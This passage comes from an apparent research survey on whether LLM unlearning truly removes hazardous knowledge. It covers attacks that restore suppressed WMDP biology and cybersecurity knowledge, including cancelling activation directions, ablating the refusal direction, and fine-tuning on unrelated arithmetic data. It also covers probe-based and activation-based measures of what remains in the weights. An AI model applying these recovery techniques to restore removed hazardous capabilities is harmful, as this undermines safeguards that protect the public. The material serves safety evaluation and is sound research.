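The researchers suggest that the deep part comes from how RMU changes neurons, the small units inside each layer. A neuron's input weights determine what it responds to, and its output weights determine what it adds to the activations. RMU changes only the output weights, so neurons that used to add something useful in response to hazardous text may now add the meaningless vector instead. Cancelling that vector would silence those neurons without restoring their old contribution. The researchers' preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

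The idea works only if the training replaced the neurons' old output instead of adding to it. Suppose a neuron used to add w and now adds w + k·u, where k is a large number. Cancelling u would restore the neuron almost completely, because besides k·u it would remove only the part of w that lay along u, which is normally tiny. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the cosine between a uniformly random direction in d dimensions and any given direction is at most ε with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2). For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 99%. The result applies only roughly to RMU's vector, whose entries are all positive. RMU's forget term does favour replacement, since it reaches its minimum only when none of the original activation remains.

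Even if the neurons did lose their old output, this wouldn't show that the model had lost the facts, because the neurons might have passed on information that later layers need to look those facts up. Restoring a little of that information could then bring back many facts.

### Training on arithmetic restores more

In August 2026, an independent researcher repeated the test on six existing unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B and added a fine-tuning attack that used only GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Three of the versions were made with RMU, NPO and gradient difference, respectively. Two more, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add a training term intended to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The sixth, IDK-AP, trains the model to say that it doesn't know the answers to forget-set questions while keeping its answers to others.

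The base model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows how much of the gap each attack recovered, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, before and after the arithmetic training.

| Version | Gap recovered by cancelling a direction | Gap recovered by arithmetic training | General accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57% | 92% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
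| ILU-RMU | 61% | 61% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 64% | 48% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 14% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | none confirmed | 59% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | none confirmed | 37% | 54.7% → 57.1% |

Cancelling the direction raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, broadly similar to the result on Zephyr-7B. Cancelling random directions, or a control direction built in the same way, had no significant effect. On this evidence alone, one might conclude that RMU had removed about two fifths of the knowledge.

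Training on arithmetic raised the same RMU model's score from 28.1% to 69.5%. School arithmetic contains no virology, and the model's general accuracy fell slightly, so neither new learning nor a general improvement explains the rise. The knowledge that had seemed missing must still have been in the weights. The 57% ceiling was a limit of the attack, and, at least in this model, most of what the earlier work called deep unlearning was also suppression.

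The true figure may be higher than 92%. Arithmetic training lowered general accuracy in four of the six versions, and it might have lowered the base model's biology score too. If the base model had dropped by 3 points to 70.2%, the RMU model would have recovered 98% of the gap. The researcher fine-tuned the base model as a control, but the published results compare every version with the base model's original score.

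The gradient difference result is much harder to interpret. That version scored 24.9% on general knowledge before the attack, so it was guessing on almost every subject. Arithmetic training raised its general accuracy by 29.8 points and its biology accuracy by 27.7. The attack seems to have repaired the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which raised the biology score along with the others. Some biology knowledge probably survived, because arithmetic training can't have taught it, but the 59% reflects both that knowledge and the repair.

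### When two attacks stop at the same place

For ILU-RMU, the two attacks reached almost the same accuracy, 57.9% and 57.8%, even though they work in very different ways. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the remaining 39% of the gap is knowledge the model no longer has.

The agreement between the two attacks is weaker evidence of a real ceiling than it looks, because both could fall short even if no knowledge was removed. Cancelling a direction also stopped at 57% for plain RMU, and arithmetic training then showed that the knowledge was still there. The 61% result for ILU-RMU, a closely related method, may reflect the same limit. That leaves arithmetic training as the main evidence for a ceiling, but ILU-RMU includes a term designed to resist this kind of attack.

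Equal totals also don't show that the attacks restored the same answers. Ignoring guesses, suppose each attack restores 61% of the forgotten questions. If they restore the same ones, the two attacks together recover 61%. If they succeed independently of each other, the share that at least one restores is

1 − 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 85%,

and if they overlap as little as possible, it is 100%. An evaluator could find out by comparing the two lists of questions, or by applying both attacks to one model. If the lists were nearly identical and the combined attack did no better, a common limit would be much more plausible, though it might still be a limit that both attacks share.

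A third attack on ILU-RMU targeted refusal. Chat models decline harmful requests largely through one direction in their activations, and cancelling it stops them refusing. Doing this to ILU-RMU cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score didn't rise, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. The attack failed to recover the knowledge because refusal wasn't how this model suppressed it. The other two attacks each raised the biology score by about 24 points, so someone who had tried only this one would have wrongly reported the unlearned model's own score as the ceiling on recovery.

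For IDK-AP, the attacks give similar but much lower results, 19% and 14%. This version learned to give particular replies, so there is less reason to expect one constant direction that an attacker could cancel. It also had the weakest general knowledge of the six, apart from the broken gradient difference version, and lost another 6 points in the arithmetic training. This damage may account for part of its apparent resistance. Nobody seems to have tested IDK-AP with the few biology examples that largely restored Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model.

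### Whether the restored answers are sound

All of these scores are based on the letter the model gives the highest probability. The researcher therefore cancelled the direction in the RMU and ILU-RMU models and had them write out answers to questions they had newly got right and questions they had got right throughout.

| Model and type of question | Reasoning supports the answer | Right letter, but the text doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
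|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Much of the unsound reasoning comes from the unlearned models' poor writing, so it does not follow that less than half of the recovery was real. Even answers that had been right all along had sound reasoning only 60% to 63% of the time, while the base model contradicted itself in only about 7% of cases. Some of the unsound reasoning also comes from guessing. On the usual assumption that a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, about 29% of the correct answers of a model scoring 53.9% are lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect sound reasoning behind those.

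The samples were small. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 answers, which would give each one a margin of error of up to 18 points. The difference between newly correct and consistently correct answers would not be reliable for either model alone. If we pool the two models, the share of answers with sound reasoning drops from 62% to 43%, which is borderline statistically significant. A smaller check after the arithmetic training found a similar pattern, but the person judging those answers knew which model had written them.

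The NPO versions are a more extreme case. NPO's biology score more than doubled to 56.4% when the researcher cancelled a direction, but the model still wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so it would give an attacker little practical help. The score may still be evidence that the weights hold biology knowledge, because it is well above the 46% that a model can reach by always choosing the longest option, and there is no obvious way that cancelling a direction could teach biology. NPO-ILU scored 44.3% after arithmetic training, which is below 46% and so is very weak evidence of remaining knowledge.

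A recovery test can help assess whether a released model could help an attacker, and written answers should carry the most weight for that purpose. It can also test whether unlearning removed the knowledge. In that case, a consistent preference for the right letter on multiple-choice questions is evidence that information remains, even without correct written answers, provided shortcuts can't explain the preference.

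### Why no single attack sets the ceiling

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues attacked versions of Zephyr-7B that they had unlearned with RAd. They used a random vector as well as directions that correspond to a concept. They found these directions by training a simple classifier on activations, for instance to distinguish true answers from false ones. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the base model scored 63.9%.

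| Attack | Random vector | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 29.7% | 26.5% | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts | 59.0% | 25.3% | 29.1% | 44.8% |
| Searching for a string to place before the question | 30.1% | 33.1% | 26.3% | 41.4% |
| Deleting weights important for forgetting | 57.2% | 56.1% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| Cancelling the direction | 62.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 62.5% |

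Cancelling the direction closed at least 96% of the gap in all four versions, and the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from sampling error. Fine-tuning recovered less than cancelling the direction, the reverse of the result for RMU on Llama-3-8B. The truthfulness version would have seemed completely resistant to an evaluator who tested it only by fine-tuning on five texts.

The training targets may explain why cancelling a direction works better on RAd than on RMU. RAd's target is the original activation plus a constant, whereas RMU's is the constant alone. Subtracting the constant from RAd therefore restores nearly everything. But the experiments also differed in how they estimated the direction and where they removed it, and a more careful attack might restore more from RMU.

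Dang, Nguyen and colleagues also recovered the knowledge fully by fine-tuning on more texts, up to 1,000, from the forget set or related subjects, but not by fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. Training on arithmetic, however, restored nearly all the knowledge in the RMU version of Llama-3-8B, so one method's resistance to a particular kind or amount of unrelated text doesn't mean a similar method will resist another.

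Their most convincing evidence against new learning comes from fine-tuning on one unlearned subject and testing on another. They had unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, and fine-tuning the random-vector version on five cybersecurity texts raised its biology accuracy from 26.8% to 58.1%. Five cybersecurity texts can't teach a model hundreds of biology answers, so the fine-tuning must have undone a change that both subjects shared. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues themselves accept that their methods may only mask the knowledge.

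A variant of this method trains a model to remove a direction from its activations instead of adding one. Removing a direction that separates requests for French from other prompts reduced the share of continuations containing French from 99% to 26%, even though the prompt asked for French. The test measured only what the model wrote, and a model that has stopped writing French may still understand it, so the drop is weak evidence of how much French remains in the weights.

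### Why some changes are harder to reverse

In all these cases, one change affects every forgotten fact in much the same way, so reversing it for some texts reverses it for the others. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed this observation into a theory and then a method that limits recovery to a much lower level.

They recorded the activations that forget-set text produces in an eight-billion-weight Llama model and applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the directions along which the activations vary most from one word to the next. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, followed by thousands of minor ones. For each component v_k, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning a relearning attack reversed:

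recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r) · v_k / (h_u − h_o) · v_k,

where h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations before unlearning, after it, and after the attack. The ratio is 0 if the attack reverses nothing and 1 if it reverses the whole change.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. The attack often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in minor components. This held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which makes the output of part of each layer perpendicular to what it was before.

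A simplified mathematical model of training gives the approximation

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−g · σ_k² · T),

where σ_k² is the variance along component k, T is the number of relearning steps and g is a positive constant. Suppose an attack has reversed 90% of the change along a component with a variance of 100. Along a component with a variance of 1, it will have reversed only about 2%, and it would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90%.

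This formula describes only how fast each component recovers. As T grows, the ratio approaches 1 for every component, so an attacker with enough computation would eventually reverse everything. Xiao and colleagues therefore also argue that recovery has a limit. Dominant components reflect what texts on a subject have in common, so the training signals from different texts add up. The signals largely cancel out in minor components, which reflect what is peculiar to each text. Training on some of the forgotten facts would then never rebuild the minor components for the rest.

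Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) applies this by subtracting the average activation direction and the leading components before calculating the forget term, which pushes the change into the minor components. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack, again holding out a fifth of the forgotten questions. They combined MCU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method that filters common patterns out of the weight updates. For comparison, they also combined CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that can be altered slightly with little effect on the model's behaviour. The table shows accuracy after the attack.

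| Version | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Adding MCU alone to RMU made almost no difference on either WMDP subject. Most of the improvement in the lower rows comes from CIR, with a further reduction from MCU. On cybersecurity, SAM did better than MCU. With the original model's score as the base, the chance-corrected ratio for the version with CIR and MCU is about 20% on cybersecurity, 4% on biology and 14% on the Years dataset, compared with 91%, 64% and 91% for RMU.

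General damage can't explain these low ceilings. The version with CIR and MCU scored between 63.8% and 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model. But the RMU version whose recovery stopped at 49.8% on biology had fallen to 45.5% on MMLU, so its ceiling is harder to interpret.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the choice of components matters. On cybersecurity, the attack reached 31.6% when MCU left out the 32 leading directions, 36.9% when it left out 32 from further down the list, and 37.6% when it left out 32 random ones. On biology, with eight directions left out, the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. This supports the theory, but the tests were very small, using a fifth of each filtered dataset, or about 41 of 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of 144 biology questions. Differences of three points between methods may be due to chance, but the difference between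 RMU and the best versions is clearly larger than that.

Xiao and colleagues then tested an attack in which the attacker also has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations on 80% of the forgotten material. This fully restored a model unlearned by gradient ascent. Against the version with CIR and MCU, it reached 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. They call this a stronger threat, and the attacker does have more information, but on cybersecurity the attack recovered less than ordinary relearning had.

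These recovery ceilings are among the lowest for language models that keep their general ability. It is uncertain whether they reflect removal, because Deeb and Roger's attack can fail when a method hides each fact in a different part of the model. MCU's own explanation resembles this case. If unlearning changes what is specific to each fact, training on some facts won't reverse the change for others, whether it destroyed the information or only displaced it. The attack with the original model's activations has the same weakness, because it also trains on some of the facts and tests on the rest.

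## Measuring what remains inside the model without restoring it

When a recovery attack fails to bring back a fact, that doesn't show whether the fact is gone or still in the model. So researchers have also tried to measure directly what remains, by examining a model's activations or weights. This usually takes less compute than an attack. But information inside a model isn't necessarily usable knowledge, so it matters how well these measurements predict what later attacks recover.

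### What a probe's accuracy implies

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, an experimenter feeds the model texts with known labels, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of them that predicts the label. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe labels new texts better than chance, the activations must carry information about the label.

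The probe's accuracy sets a minimum on that information through a result called Fano's inequality. For two equally common labels and a probe with error rate e,

I(Y; Z) ≥ 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Here Y is the label, Z is the activations, and I is the mutual information that Deeb and Roger use to define removal. This inequality gives the minimums of 0.19 and 0.53 bits in the earlier example of the WHO's founding year. If a probe is right only 60% of the time, the activations carry at least 0.03 bits about the label, out of a possible 1. The inequality gives no maximum, because a different classifier might extract more.

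Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes on every layer of an eight-billion-weight Llama model after unlearning on TOFU. The label was whether a text belonged to the forget set. After every unlearning method they tried, the probes could still tell. (They justify the approach with a weaker form of Fano's inequality, which never excludes anything when there are only two labels. The form above supports the same argument.)

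### Dividing the information between two models

A probe on the unlearned model doesn't show how much information unlearning took away. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model with the base model, using a technique called partial information decomposition. If B and U are the activations that the same text produces in the base model and the unlearned model, then

I(Y; B) = information only in B + information in both,

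I(Y; U) = information only in U + information in both.

They call the information found only in the base model "unlearned knowledge" and the information found in both models "residual knowledge". (The full decomposition has one more part, for information that appears only when someone looks at both sets of activations together.)

The equations have too many unknowns to solve, so Goel and colleagues estimate the residual knowledge separately. They train one probe on each model's final layer and penalise the pair for disagreeing. The residual knowledge is the initial uncertainty about the label minus the probes' average prediction error, both in bits. For example, if there are two equally common labels, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If both probes always give the right label a probability of 80%, the error is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, and the residual knowledge is 0.68 bits. Subtracting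 the residual knowledge from the information in the base model gives the unlearned knowledge.

Imperfect probes tend to understate what the two models share, so a high residual figure is good evidence that information remains. A high figure for unlearned knowledge is weaker evidence of removal, because it can include information that is still in the unlearned model but that the probes missed.

The table gives the results for the Llama model on TOFU. The main score measures how closely each model resembles one trained only on the retain set. The last column adds the two estimates.

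| Method | TOFU's main score | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.67 bits |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.73 | 0.67 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.81 bits |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.89 bits |
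| Retrained | 1.00 | – | 0.002 bits | – |

SimNPO and RMU have nearly the same main score, but SimNPO leaves almost twice as much residual knowledge as RMU. The methods ranked in the same order on a Gemma and a Qwen model.

The exact figures are less reliable than their order. By the first equation, the sum is the information in the base model's activations, which unlearning a copy of the model can't change. The sum should therefore be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so some of the estimates must be wrong by more than a tenth of a bit.

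The probe could also be picking up an author's name, a topic or a style of writing, because its label is membership of the forget set, not the answer to a question. Goel and colleagues controlled for this on TOFU. Their retrained models, which process the same names and style, had only 0.002 to 0.003 bits of residual knowledge. This suggests that the probes were detecting an effect of the original training.

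The control result is a little surprising, because the questions given to a retrained model still contain the author's name. A probe trained on other questions about that author could use the name to identify questions from the forget set. The name wouldn't help if the probe were trained and tested on questions about different authors, but Goel and colleagues don't describe how they divided the questions.

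RMU's low score is also hard to explain. RMU pushes the activations of forget-set text in one constant direction, which should make that text easier to recognise. The base model's activations also reveal whether text is in the forget set, so two agreeing probes should find a lot of shared information. The score may be low because the pair of probes was difficult to train.

On MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter material, all 15 residual figures, for five methods on three models, differ from the corresponding TOFU figures by exactly 0.01 bits, which is remarkably close for such different texts. Goel and colleagues report no retrained model for MUSE, where topic and style could reveal more than they do among TOFU's invented authors.

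Goel and colleagues then tested whether residual knowledge predicts the success of two attacks from Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning and cancelling a refusal direction. Depending on the model family, the association was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for cancelling the direction. A standard privacy test was a weaker predictor in every case, with associations of 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for cancelling the direction. Goel and colleagues describe these figures both as correlations and as regression coefficients. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for 36% to 50% of the variation in the success of fine-tuning and 20% to 31% for cancelling the direction. That is enough to help decide which models to attack first, but not to replace the attacks.

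### How far the activations move

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how much unlearning changes a model's internals and whether the change predicts recovery. They mostly used abstracts of scientific papers and computer code as the material to forget, and three main kinds of measurement:

- **PCA distance** uses the two directions along which the base model's activations vary most at each layer. It measures how far the average activation moves in the plane of those directions, then averages over the layers.
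- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how each model arranges a set of texts. It records how similar the activations of every pair of texts are in each model, and scores the match between the two records from 0 to 1.
- **Fisher information** measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight, using the average squared gradient of the log-probability.

In symbols, the PCA distance is

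(1/L) Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²),

where L is the number of layers, the sum runs over them, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the movements of the average along the two directions. Adding the same vector to every activation can make this distance large without destroying any information. CKA ignores such a shift because it subtracts the average first, so the measures are more informative together.

Xu and colleagues sort forgetting into four kinds, by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. It is reversible if relearning restores accuracy on the forget set almost to its original level. It is catastrophic if accuracy on retained material also collapses, and non-catastrophic if that accuracy hardly changes. The goal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. They set no numerical thresholds and acknowledge that precise ones would be difficult to define.

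Their clearest example of reversible, catastrophic forgetting comes from Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0%, and relearning brought it back to 78.2%. The PCA distance from the base model rose from 0 to 31.7, then fell to 1.0. Other attacks on the same unlearned model, which were rephrased questions, a jailbreak, five worked examples in the prompt and rounding the weights to four bits, all left accuracy at 0.03% or less.

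A score of zero therefore didn't mean the model was beyond repair, but the return to 78.2% doesn't show how much forgotten knowledge survived. The model had also lost general abilities, so much of the gain could be the return of ordinary language skills, which help predict any text. In addition, the main experiments used the forget set itself for relearning, with no comparison to a model that had never been trained on it. When Xu and colleagues trained the same unlearned model on an equal amount of unrelated text, accuracy still reached 65.7%. Relearning the forgotten texts therefore can't explain most of the recovery, but the repair of general skills still could.

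The distance before relearning predicted recovery when the model and the unlearning method stayed the same, but much less reliably across different models and methods.

| Model and method | PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 31.7 | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 133.2 | 0.05% | 2.1% |
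| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 40.4 | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 2.6 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 33.9 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 1.3 | 20.6% | 43.6% |

Unlearning was reversible when it moved the activations a distance of about 32 on Yi-6B and about 40 on Qwen3-14B, but not when it moved them about 34 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even within Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO moved the activations less than the milder gradient ascent did, yet accuracy recovered far less after NPO. Activation scales differ between models, so an evaluator would have to run some attacks to calibrate the distance for each model, and probably for each method.

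The distance may also largely reflect how aggressive the unlearning was. The three Yi-6B results differ in the learning rate, which a developer knows without examining any activations. To be worth measuring, the distance should predict recovery better than the learning rate and the number of rounds do.

Xu and colleagues found one case of nearly irreversible forgetting without catastrophic damage. The method changed only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. On Yi-6B, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on retained material also fell by 14 points, and the attack was limited. In their main experiments with other methods, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They therefore call the forgetting on Yi-6B "seemingly irreversible".

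### Putting parts of the base model back

PCA distance shows how large a change is but not which parts of the model caused it. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) located the change by copying parts of the base model into the unlearned one and checking how far this restored the base model's output.

Their experiment relies on a common description of how a language model stores facts. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which seems to store much of the factual knowledge. The MLP's output is

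M = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

The value vectors v₁ to vₙ are weights that stay the same for every text, and each can favour certain words or ideas. The coefficients m₁ to mₙ depend on the text and set how strongly the layer uses each vector. Unlearning could therefore change the vectors themselves, or only how strongly the model uses them.

Hong and colleagues measure the effect of each replacement with the Knowledge Recovery Score:

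score = 1 − D(restored, base) / D(unlearned, base),

where D is the mean squared difference between two models' raw scores for the next word. If the difference is 5 after unlearning and 1 after a replacement, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that the output matches the base model's exactly. They averaged it over 30 words of output for each of ten questions about a concept.

One study tested gradient difference and DPO on Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, for each model. It replaced parts in five consecutive layers at a time.

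| Part taken from the base model | Knowledge Recovery Score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, later layers | above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at best |

In the last row, the output returned almost to normal while the model was still using its own value vectors, so unlearning can't have changed those vectors much in any way that matters. This may not hold for RMU, which trains the output weights of the MLP, where the value vectors are. The low score for value vectors is weaker evidence that they were left intact, because if unlearning had damaged both the vectors and the coefficients, repairing only the vectors might achieve little.

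However, the score overstates how much knowledge remains in the unlearned model, because the copied coefficients bring in information from the base model. By the last layers, the base model has already retrieved the answer and its coefficients reflect that, so copying them comes close to giving the unlearned model the answer. Feng and colleagues' objection to attacks that use the base model applies here with more force. An evaluator could check for this by copying the same coefficients into a model that was never taught the knowledge. A high score there would mean that the coefficients were supplying the answer.

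The score is therefore better at locating the change than at measuring surviving knowledge. Hong and colleagues' main experiments don't compare it with relearning results, so they don't show whether a model with a score of 0.9 recovers knowledge more easily than one with a score of 0.5. But the location of the change may explain why recovery is easy. If unlearning has mainly changed how the last layers use intact vectors, fine-tuning only has to reverse that change.

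### Networks with readable weights

None of these measures can be checked against a true answer, because nobody can read a fact directly from the weights of a large model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks, whose weights can be read this way. The method comes from *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, which sorts the weights and biases of small networks by sign to explain how the networks compute logical statements.

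According to that theory, a network gives each feature it computes a code spread over several neurons, shared by the feature's inputs. To compute "A and B", for instance, the network might give A and B matching weights into the same group of neurons. Because one neuron can belong to several codes, the network looks impossible to interpret one neuron at a time, but the codes are visible in the pattern of the signs of the weights.

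This allows a direct test of removal. The network has lost the feature if the shared code for "A and B" disappears after unlearning, and has only suppressed it if the code is still there but the output has changed. Kodama and colleagues apply standard unlearning methods to such networks, check whether the target concept is still in the weights, and then test how easily different kinds of fine-tuning bring it back.

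The approach could show which measures to trust, since an experimenter could run a probe or calculate a PCA distance on the same network and compare the result with the weights. The recovery rates may not hold for language models, which have dozens of layers and may store a fact in many places.

### Scattered activations as a sign of ignorance

Most of the measures above need the base model for comparison. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose one that needs only the unlearned model. They make an anonymous version of a question about a concept, for instance by changing "Harry Potter" to "Alex Ryden", and subtract the model's activations for this version from those for the original. This should cancel the grammar and leave what the model associates with the name.

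They expect these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the concept, and to scatter if it doesn't. They call the scattering activation fragmentation. One of their measures divides the questions into ten groups, finds the average direction for each group, and calculates the average squared distance between those directions:

scatter = 2 − 2c̄,

where c̄ is the average cosine between two groups' directions. The result is 0 if all the groups point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. Another measure is an entropy,

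S₂ = −log₂(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along one principal direction. It is 0 if all the differences lie along a single line and 3 if they spread evenly over eight directions.

In ten models, Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors. Both measures were higher for the TOFU questions in every model. The scatter measure, which ranges from 0 to 2, was higher by an average of 1.2.

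This gap probably doesn't reflect only knowledge. The Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world with recurring characters. A random sample of 100 questions about 200 authors will cover about 80 different people, so the directions should scatter more even if the model knew all of them. Adding Star Wars as a second known subject, as Peleg and colleagues did, doesn't help, because it is also a single world. A fairer test would use an invented world that no model has seen, or questions about 80 real authors.

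The size of the effect also depends heavily on how it is calculated. For the scatter measure, the gap was 18.9 times the typical variation between models at the layer chosen for best separating the two subjects, 3.0 times at a fixed depth of 80% of the layers, and 0.7 times in a separate check of the number of groups.

The study tested whether fragmentation predicts recovery by unlearning Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare from three models with five methods, which gave about 45 unlearned models to attack. Greater scatter was associated with less recovery from worked examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). Higher entropy was associated with more recovery from steering the activations towards the concept (+0.48). The best entropy result for an attack that searches for a string to add to the prompt was also positive (+0.45). It used the original activations, without subtracting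 the anonymous version. None of the measures significantly predicted the result of a privacy test.

Correlations of this size account for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. The change of sign is a bigger problem, because an evaluator who found highly scattered activations would expect less recovery from one attack and more from another. Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples rely on a single coherent direction, while the other attacks benefit from having many, but they haven't tested this. The choice of measure also matters. In a comparison that included models without unlearning as well, scatter had a correlation of −0.45 with steering, opposite in sign to the entropy result.

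The attack whose results were predicted best also recovered almost nothing from any of the models, so the correlation of −0.51 concerns small differences near zero. None of the four tests used relearning, which has restored the most knowledge in many other experiments. No measure in the comparison was best for every attack. CKA from Xu and colleagues predicted the results of the string search better than scatter did, while scatter was better at predicting those of worked examples and slightly better for steering.

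### Knowledge that probes miss and traces that nobody can use

A linear probe can miss information that a model's activations contain. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is "yes" when they have the same sign. Together, the activations determine the label, so they carry a full bit of information about it. But no weighted sum of the two separates the labels, so a linear probe can't identify the label reliably. A more flexible classifier would find the rule, but it would need more data and be more likely to learn accidental patterns.

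A probe also measures only the activations that a particular text produces, while the knowledge is in the weights. After RMU, the later layers may still store a fact but not get the input needed to retrieve it, so a probe would detect little of it. Goel and colleagues found that RMU left the least residual knowledge of any unlearning method they tested. Yet training on school arithmetic restored 92% of the biology accuracy that an RMU version of Llama-3-8B had lost. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different data and measured different things, but a low probe score after RMU is weak evidence of removal.

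The opposite error is to find a trace that has no practical value. Xu and colleagues ran a privacy test that uses output probabilities to tell forget-set texts from others. On Yi-6B, the test's AUROC was 0.71 before unlearning and 0.26 after the harshest gradient ascent. Relearning raised it to 0.75, but accuracy on the forget set was only 2%. The model's probabilities distinguished the forgotten texts from others, but the model could no longer predict their contents. Some of this signal may have come from the relearning, which had just trained the model on those texts.

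A probe can recognise forget-set questions by an author's name, which isn't evidence that the model still knows the forgotten facts. Training the probe to predict a forgotten answer, rather than whether a question is in the forget set, can reduce this problem. For example, the experimenter could train it to predict whether a person was born before or after 1950, then test it on people left out of its training. If the probe succeeded on the unlearned model and failed on a model never taught those facts, it would have found knowledge that survived unlearning. Only an attack could then show whether the unlearned model can still state that knowledge.

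## Does incomplete recovery show that knowledge was removed?

When an attack restores 60% of the knowledge a model lost, it is tempting to conclude that unlearning removed the other 40%. With f as the fraction restored, the argument runs as follows:

1. The attack restored a fraction f of the lost knowledge.
2. The attack would have restored any of that knowledge still in the weights.
3. So the weights no longer contain the rest.
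4. So unlearning removed a fraction 1 − f.

Guessing, practice with the question format and new learning can all inflate f, and net recovery corrects for much of this. But even an exact value of f would not show that knowledge was removed, because attacks often miss knowledge that is still there.

### An attack gives only a lower bound

Let R be the fraction of the lost knowledge that the weights still contain. An attack that adds no information can't restore more than this, so if it restores a fraction f, R is at least f. If several attacks restore different fractions, R is at least the highest of them. Unlearning therefore removed at most 1 − f of the lost knowledge, and may have removed none of it.

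Deeb and Roger include this maximum in their definition of the best unlearning method, U*:

U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack],

where E averages over ways of dividing the facts between the attack and the test. The maximum covers every possible attack, while an experiment can only try a few.

The gap between f and R can be large. One attack may restore nothing while another succeeds, as Yoon, Hong and colleagues found with the fictitious authors in TOFU. SCRUB suppressed the forgotten names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but training on similarly phrased questions about other authors restored the names completely. Recovery can also depend on the type of question. Qian and colleagues found higher recovery on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on direct ones, for five unlearning methods and most of the models they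 tested.

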